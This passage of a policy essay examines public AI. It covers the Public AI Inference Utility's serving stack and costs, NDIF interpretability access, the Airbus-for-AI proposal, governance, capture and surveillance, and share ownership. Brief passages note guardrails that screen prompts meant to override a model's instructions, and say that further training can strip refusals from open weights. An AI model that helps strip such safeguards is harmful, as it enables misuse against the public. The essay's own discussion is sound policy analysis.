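Suppose someone in Lyon wants Apertus to explain a rental contract. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes most of the steps that follow. She types her question into a chat page based on Open WebUI, an open-source program. A developer would send it from their own software through an API, a connection between programs. An Amazon firewall screens the traffic, and Amazon's Cognito service checks her login. Since July 2026, users of the smaller Apertus model have been able to skip the login,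 according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

Another Amazon product, Bedrock Guardrails, then checks the text for personal information, abuse, prohibited topics and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) puts the extra delay at 5 to 8%. A router checks that she has not used up her quota and sends the question to one of the donated clusters. There, a program called vLLM runs the model, batching her question with other people's to keep the processors busy. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus can run on ordinary Intel processors, but the 70-billion-parameter version needs GPUs. The answer then comes back to the chat page. At launch, answers from the Zurich cluster carried a small line naming Zurich and Amazon.

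Jourdan and colleagues say the Zurich system kept questions and user data within Swiss jurisdiction, but that can only apply to questions sent to Zurich. The Utility also sent a significant part of its traffic to servers in Austria run by the cloud company Exoscale and to the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. A government that wants sovereign AI, which it can run under its own jurisdiction, would need to control where questions are sent as well as choose a public model.

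### What it costs

The team allotted over 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025 on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The Zurich part had three groups of eight GPUs and a budget of about $124,000 in Amazon credits for three months. The team planned for 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak it attributed to Meta's Llama 3 launch.

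| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs running all September | 115,000 GPU-hours ÷ 720 hours | about 160 |
| Zurich GPU-hours in three months, if run continuously | 24 GPUs × 2,160 hours | about 52,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour in Zurich | $124,000 ÷ 52,000 | about $2.40 |
| Monthly cost per simultaneous user | $124,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 2,500 | about $17 |

Most users are not online at the same time. If one in twenty were online at the busiest time, the service would cost less than a dollar a month per user. The $17 is also a planning figure, and the real cost was probably lower, because the credits lasted far longer than the team had projected. Public AI attributes this to efficient batching, cheaper Intel processors and careful management of traffic. A fall in use after the launch could have had the same effect. But the figure excludes labour, and Amazon's engineers helped to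 design the system and worked late nights after it opened.

Serving a whole country would cost much more. Public AI describes the September allotment as a "Geneva-sized amount of inference", about what a city of that size spends on consumer computing in a month. At $1.50 to $2.40 per GPU-hour, it was worth roughly $170,000 to $275,000. Geneva has about 200,000 people and Switzerland about nine million, so the same service for all of Switzerland would cost roughly $90 million to $150 million a year. This is a rough estimate from one launch month, and newer models may raise the cost. Apertus 1.5, for example, has an optional reasoning mode that uses more computing because it produces more text.

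### Use, money and suppliers

Public AI told its newsletter readers that the Utility had more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week. Jourdan and colleagues later reported thousands of active users a day and a peak of thousands at once. A service with thousands of simultaneous users would normally have many more over a day, so the peak probably came around the launch. Jourdan and colleagues work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, and their article ends by inviting readers to contact an Amazon sales team. Even by their figures, the service works but has a small audience.

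The service does best on public access. Anyone can use the chat page, and in September 2025 developers could send up to 20 requests a minute for free, according to a comment under the announcement by Hugging Face (2025). But access is limited by donated capacity, and the service was planned for a few thousand simultaneous users, which is far from universal access.

The Utility falls short on accountability. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) calls the governance public because the funding, choice of models and operating principles are open, and it invites communities to help decide the standing instructions that the model receives for their country. People can see how the team makes decisions, but the white paper says they should also have the power to overrule those decisions. Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* (2025) names Metagov, a private nonprofit, as the company behind the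 service. A Swiss voter who dislikes how the Utility runs a Swiss public model has no obvious way to change how it is run.

The biggest problem is keeping the service running permanently. The team's 2025 plan was to support free access with donated GPU time and advertising, then add paid "Plus" and "Pro" tiers, and eventually rely on states and institutions for long-term stability. Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund the team itself. Public computing centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia already provide some state support in the form of computing time. But donors can stop giving, and free access supported by advertising resembles the social media model that the white paper warns about. The Network had also suggested that public AI should keep users' information away from advertisers. Advertising doesn't necessarily require sharing that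 information, but it gives the operator an incentive to weaken the protection.

The dependence on Amazon and Intel is serious but partly reversible. The models, the chat page and the program that runs the models are all open, so the team could move them to other machines, though it would have to replace Amazon's login system, safety filter and database. It already uses several suppliers. After the first Amazon credits, much of the work moved to Intel's processors, which now help to run EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models as well as the smaller Apertus. The Utility also advertises both companies to governments that might become customers.

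The Utility has not solved the data problem either. By default it does not train on users' conversations or share them, which is good for privacy but leaves the public labs without the feedback that closed companies get. Public AI would like to let people contribute their conversations, perhaps in exchange for the "Plus" tier.

A public body may take over part of this work. Public AI had argued that national supercomputing centres were not equipped to run models for the public around the clock. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre was launching its own inference service for Apertus in July 2026, but only for the centre's users.

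Metagov has also started a paid alternative, the Inference Cooperative. Dues start at $5 a month, and every member gets a vote in its governance and $15 of monthly credit for the chat page and API. Members can choose models that run in encrypted environments or on renewable power, or models that were publicly developed. The cooperative gives users more control than the Utility does, and its dues provide income that does not depend on donors. But if a member pays $5 and uses all $15 of credit, someone else has to cover the difference, and the cooperative expects its prices to change. It also answers to its members rather than the public, so people who cannot or will not pay have no say.

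### Looking inside models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has public funding, which the Utility lacks. The National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for it. Its lead principal investigator is David Bau, a co-author of the 2023 proposal, according to the university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). NDIF runs on a supercomputer in Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

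To study how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to read and change the numbers inside it as it runs. Commercial APIs do not allow this, and few laboratories can run the largest open models themselves. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%.

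NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment in Python with a library called NNsight, which turns it into instructions for which of the model's internal values to read or change, and when. The server carries out these instructions while the model runs and sends back only the results the researcher wants to keep. In one example, a few lines of code activate three neurons in a Llama model, which then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment leaves the stored model unchanged, so many researchers can share one copy. In tests, using the shared copy was faster than loading a private one for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

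Vincent and colleagues wanted a public operator to give researchers this kind of access, but private companies still decide which models it covers. NDIF's list includes Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and a small OpenAI model. Although the machine is public, researchers need the provider's permission to use a model. NDIF cannot provide access to closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the system without revealing their weights, but NDIF cannot require them to.

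### An Airbus for AI

The Utility also depends on public labs continuing to produce models worth running. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland jointly form a "Public AI Company". European governments created Airbus because their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. In the proposed AI company, each country would nominate a public lab or a private company as a member. The members would share computing power, train base models together and sell access through one API. Each country would adapt the models to its own languages and run them in its own data centres.

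The plan starts with two to four labs. Its first product would take ten people three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Tan and Jackson's group estimates would cost $150,000. It would run existing open models to build demand, because training a $2 billion frontier model first would be a poor way to test demand. Demand is a reasonable concern, since Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had less than 4% of the chatbot market in France in 2025. The plan's safeguards include leaving commercial decisions to managers, refusing permanent national quotas and planning for a shutdown if the company fails.

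Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, also wants these countries to cooperate but thinks the job is far bigger. In an interview published by Reed, he estimates that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. In *The Moonshot*, he dismisses sovereign strategies that do not compete at the frontier as "sovereignty theatre". If he is right, a $150,000 prototype is little evidence of whether the full company could work, but his standard is too strict for a baseline service.

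The business model is a more immediate difficulty. An October article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes an Airbus for AI that would give its base models away. Unlike Airbus, which never had to compete with companies selling exact copies of its aircraft, a lab that releases its weights competes with hosts that can run the same model without paying for its training. Public labs already lose revenue this way. The members could earn money from their own adapted versions, guaranteed government orders or better service. Otherwise, their governments would have to keep paying for each new model.

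## Political control, capture and misuse in state-provided AI

A government that pays for an AI model gains some power over the model's answers, and supporters of public AI want citizens to share that power. Vincent and colleagues wrote that public AI has "an enforceable form of democratic input built in", such as hearings or a vote. How much the public could change through this input depends on when it is given, because developers set different parts of a model's behaviour at different times.

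### What citizens could change in a model

Developers first choose the training data. If they later regret a choice, they may have to pay to train the whole model again. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the developers adjust its parameters so that it gives answers more like the ones people preferred. Repeating this step costs much less than retraining the whole model. The operator then adds standing instructions and filters, which it can rewrite in an afternoon.

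Hearings are best suited to decisions about training data. Before training a model, an agency could publish its list of sources and hear from newspapers that object to the use of their articles, or from speakers of a small language who want more of their texts included. But officials can ignore this testimony unless the law makes them give reasons that a court can review.

A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear from experts and make recommendations, would suit post-training. Its members could decide how much medical advice a public assistant should give before sending someone to a doctor, or whether it should ever offer an opinion on abortion. Engineers would still have to turn the recommendations into sample answers and tests, which would leave them a lot of discretion. To have real control, the assembly would need to see the test results and be able to send the model back.

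If developers train on citizens' ratings, the public influences the model continuously, but heavy users have most of that influence, and an organised group could flood the system with ratings. Citizens also don't decide how developers use their ratings. A vote works for large questions, such as whether to fund the service at all, but would be poorly suited to details such as the wording of a filter.

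A charter and an independent board serve mainly to limit the government. *Public AI – White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes Brandon Jackson's proposal for a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC, which has a royal charter that protects its editorial independence. A charter for a public model could bar ministers from changing the standing instructions and require the operator to publish every change, and a board could enforce both rules. The protection would be incomplete, since British governments still put pressure on the BBC through the licence fee and the choice of its chair.

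"Built in" is too strong a term for these arrangements, because a country has to create each one deliberately and can run a public model without any of them.

### How public is public AI?

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares the programmes of nine governments: China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Canada, the United States and the EU. It covers any government effort to develop hardware, cloud computing, models or applications but, unlike the 2024 Vanderbilt paper, leaves out regulation. It identifies four approaches, which many countries mix.

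| Approach | Example | What the government does | Who makes most of the decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsourced provision | IndiaAI | Arranges discounted use of over 18,000 GPUs from ten companies, which still own them | Officials choose the suppliers, and the companies run the machines |
| Networked collaboration | Canada | Funds three AI institutes through a research organisation, CIFAR | Researchers |
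| State-corporate fusion | United Arab Emirates | Invests through state funds in firms such as G42 | People who are officials and investors at once |
| Public option | Japan's ABCI supercomputer | Builds the machine and sells time on it to researchers and companies | A national research institute |

ABCI is the easiest of these to recognise as a public service. A research group applies online, buys at least $1,400 worth of computing, and can earn more computing by publishing its data. In the Emirates, by contrast, the chairman of G42 is both the national security adviser and the president's brother. Sitaraman and Parek say such an arrangement makes it hard to know whether a decision serves the public or private gain.

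They also class Falcon, a language model from an Emirati state research institute, as a public option, because the state funded and built it. But Emiratis cannot vote their rulers out, so Falcon lacks the democratic input that Vincent and colleagues expected public funding and ownership to bring.

Sieker and colleagues offer a finer scale, the "gradient of publicness", which has six levels. They judge a project by its attributes (whether people can freely access and reuse it), its functions (whether it serves a public goal) and the degree of public control over it. PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released for anyone to use, is at level 1. The EU's AI Factories are at level 3. OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, is at level 5 rather than 6 because it depends on Google's computers. Spain's ALIA, which a public research centre trained on a public supercomputer, is at level 6.

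Apertus appeared a few months after the white paper, but it belongs at level 6 with ALIA because it is very open, it serves languages that companies neglect, and public institutions trained it on a public machine. When the Inference Utility runs it on Amazon's computers, it drops to level 5. If a company downloads it and hides it inside a paid product, little about it is public. As Vincent and colleagues wrote in 2023, one set of weights can be public, private or open-source.

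The scale measures independence from big companies better than it measures the power of citizens. Sieker and colleagues credit Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings, with high public control, although it belongs to Mozilla, a private organisation. A project can also reach level 6 without a hearing, a vote or an independent board. *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* (Cominassi and Bani, November 2026) distinguishes between who pays for a system, who controls it and who decides its purpose. Cominassi and Bani use ALIA as their example of what public money can build. They warn that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed and impossible to audit, and they want the choices put to voters before the French and Italian elections of 2027.

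### Slow, wasteful and badly chosen

Some critics think governments, even democratic ones, should have less control over AI. Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms test competing ideas. He argues that under government ownership, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get built, and competition would stagnate. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

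Thierer writes about nationalisation, including partial stakes in companies, and much of his argument does not apply to a public option, which leaves private firms free to build what they like. But public AI does require officials to pick technologies, and they risk public money, whereas a company that chose badly would lose its own. The designers of Britain's research computing programme chose Intel processors for Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, because they worried that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them to Nvidia's chips. Sitaraman and Parek couldn't yet say whether this would make the machine less competitive. IndiaAI gives work to the lowest bidders first, and critics fear that it will get processors near the end of their useful life.

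Tan and colleagues concede that public technology projects have a long history of inefficiency, but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as counterexamples. They also name CERN, the European Research Council and the web standards body W3C as institutions that reward quality and resist capture.

Hubble is an odd precedent for a government chatbot. It reached orbit in 1990, years late, with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct in 1993. It was still worth building, partly because astronomers had no rival telescope to switch to. GPS took about two decades to complete and had no commercial competitor either. CERN runs machines that no company would want to pay for. The European Research Council awards grants and W3C writes standards, so neither has to attract users to a consumer service. These are good precedents for public computing centres, shared research and common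 standards, but they offer little evidence about whether a government can run a chatbot whose users can switch to a better one at any time. Airbus, the mixed structure that Tan and colleagues also mention, is a closer precedent because it had to win customers from Boeing, but it needed government support for decades.

Tan and colleagues' other reply, that governments already spend public money on AI for their own use and that the aim is mainly to make this spending serve the public more, is better. The alternative to a public model is then often a government contract with a private supplier, which can also be slow and wasteful. This argument is strongest where the state is the customer, as in a tax office. It does less to justify a free service for the whole population, which would be a new expense.

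Politics adds waste that companies mostly avoid. Britain's new government cancelled about $1.7 billion of computing projects after the 2024 election, and by January 2025 it was planning to expand public computing again. A charter with a multi-year budget would reduce this problem, but it would also make a bad project harder to stop.

### Who gets the benefit

Contractors may benefit more from public AI than the public does. Sitaraman and Parek expect outsourcing and state-corporate fusion to deepen inequality, because the returns go to private owners. They also warn that a government that depends on a few suppliers may become reluctant to regulate them. India's competition for useful AI applications is generous to developers. The winners keep the intellectual property, while the government pays up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000) and can use the product for four years.

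Building a public supercomputer doesn't remove the problem, since most of the money for processors goes to Nvidia. Sieker and colleagues reply that public infrastructure has always used commercial parts, and that depending on them is harmful only when the state loses the ability to direct the project. They want governments to attach conditions to public computing time, such as open publication of the results, and to hold companies that build on public resources to the same rules. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness suggested giving start-ups free computing in exchange for royalties, dividends or an option on their shares.

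Such terms should work on a start-up that badly needs GPUs, but they would have much less effect on Nvidia, which has plenty of other customers. Choosing Intel for Dawn was an attempt to address this directly, but one public buyer is too small to change the market.

### Propaganda, censorship and surveillance

Governments can capture a public model as well. People ask chatbots about their debts, their illnesses and whom to vote for. A government that ran the service could slant the answers before an election, block subjects it disliked, or keep a record of who had asked what.

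According to Sitaraman and Parek, China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, organises data for AI developers, including data the state has collected through surveillance. They cite early evidence that firms with access to surveillance data for government work went on to develop commercial products faster. A government with economic ambitions therefore has a reason to share data about its citizens, apart from any wish to control them.

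Openness is the best response to fears of censorship. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity published an "un-censored" version within weeks, which outsiders could not have done with a closed model. If a public body published its weights, its training data and every version of the model, researchers could compare them and would have a fair chance of catching a deliberate change. A public option also leaves people free to use other AI systems. Private ownership does not guarantee protection from state pressure, since governments can threaten or reward companies.

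Openness protects people less well against surveillance. Published weights don't show what a government's server records or which standing instructions it adds to a user's question. Citizens also need a law against storing their questions, an operator outside the ministries, and inspectors who can check the servers. These safeguards would do little in a country whose government ignores its courts, and a popular state chatbot would probably do more harm than good there.

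### Misuse of an open model

The technique that removes censorship from an open model can also remove its refusal to help with a crime. Vincent and colleagues list risks such as persuasive misinformation, dangerous substances and the discovery of security holes, and say that a public system must limit them while staying accessible. Two ways to do this are monitoring how people use the model and governing how developers create it. They favour governing development, partly because it is hard to monitor a model on somebody's own computer.

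Governing creation might mean leaving some virology papers out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and testing it before release. Leaving material out can work for narrow, specialised knowledge. It works much less well against hacking, because a model needs nearly the same skills to find a security hole as to fix one, and a programming assistant without those skills would be poor. Once someone has the weights, they can easily undo refusals with further training. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot reliably keep up the testing and monitoring.

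For a highly capable model, each way of providing access has a drawback. If the public body releases the weights, it cannot recall them or see what people do with them. If it keeps the model on its own servers and screens users' questions, it can stop some misuse, but the state is then reading what citizens ask. If it reserves the strongest version for approved users, the service is no longer open to everyone.

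Where full transparency would be unsafe, Vincent and colleagues suggest public audits. Tan and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. The first, about where private audits are now, gives outside testers limited access, while the fourth is meant to be reliable enough for international treaties. They think public funding could make the third or fourth level normal. That would be an improvement, but an auditor can only report that a model is dangerous, and somebody still has to decide who may use it.

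Misuse of public models is not yet an urgent problem because they are far behind the best private ones, but it would become urgent if they caught up. In 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and a public agency with a legal duty to serve everyone would find it harder to hold a model back.

### Owning shares instead

A government could also try to control the most powerful models by owning part of the companies that make them. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for this in June 2026 in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times. His bill followed on 18 June and would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

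*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases the fund's $7 trillion value on current share prices. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American. Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear the losses if the shares fell. This is only partly right, because although the government would have paid nothing for the shares, a fall in their price would also shrink the fund and its payments.

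The idea attracted unexpected support. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, though less than 50%. The same week, Trump told reporters that a stake would almost become "a partnership with the American public" and that AI executives would come to the White House to discuss it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes Trump calling it "a beautiful thing".

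Owning shares in AI companies gives a government different powers from owning AI infrastructure. With half the votes and half the board seats, it might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which it could not do by running a public chatbot. It would also receive part of the profits. But it would not get a model that researchers can inspect, or civil servants who know how to build one, and users would still depend on the same few companies.

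Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, object that owning stock in AI companies gives the state the wrong incentives. (The author is Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, not the senator.) A government whose fund grows with Nvidia's share price will want Nvidia to sell more chips, and may weaken regulation or tolerate less competition to help it. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the plan because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock. They would instead tax the companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and build a public option separately.

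Their main evidence is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but has not made them greener. The comparison is weak because the fund usually holds only a few percent of a company, too little to dictate its policy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say that public shareholdings in Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad. A large stake can apparently change a company's conduct, but it also gives the government more to lose when the company does badly, so the worry about incentives remains.

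Much would depend on who votes the shares. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Trump administration's existing stakes have no comparable arrangement. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public equity, complain that, with little or no public debate, the administration took 10% of Intel and made shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies.
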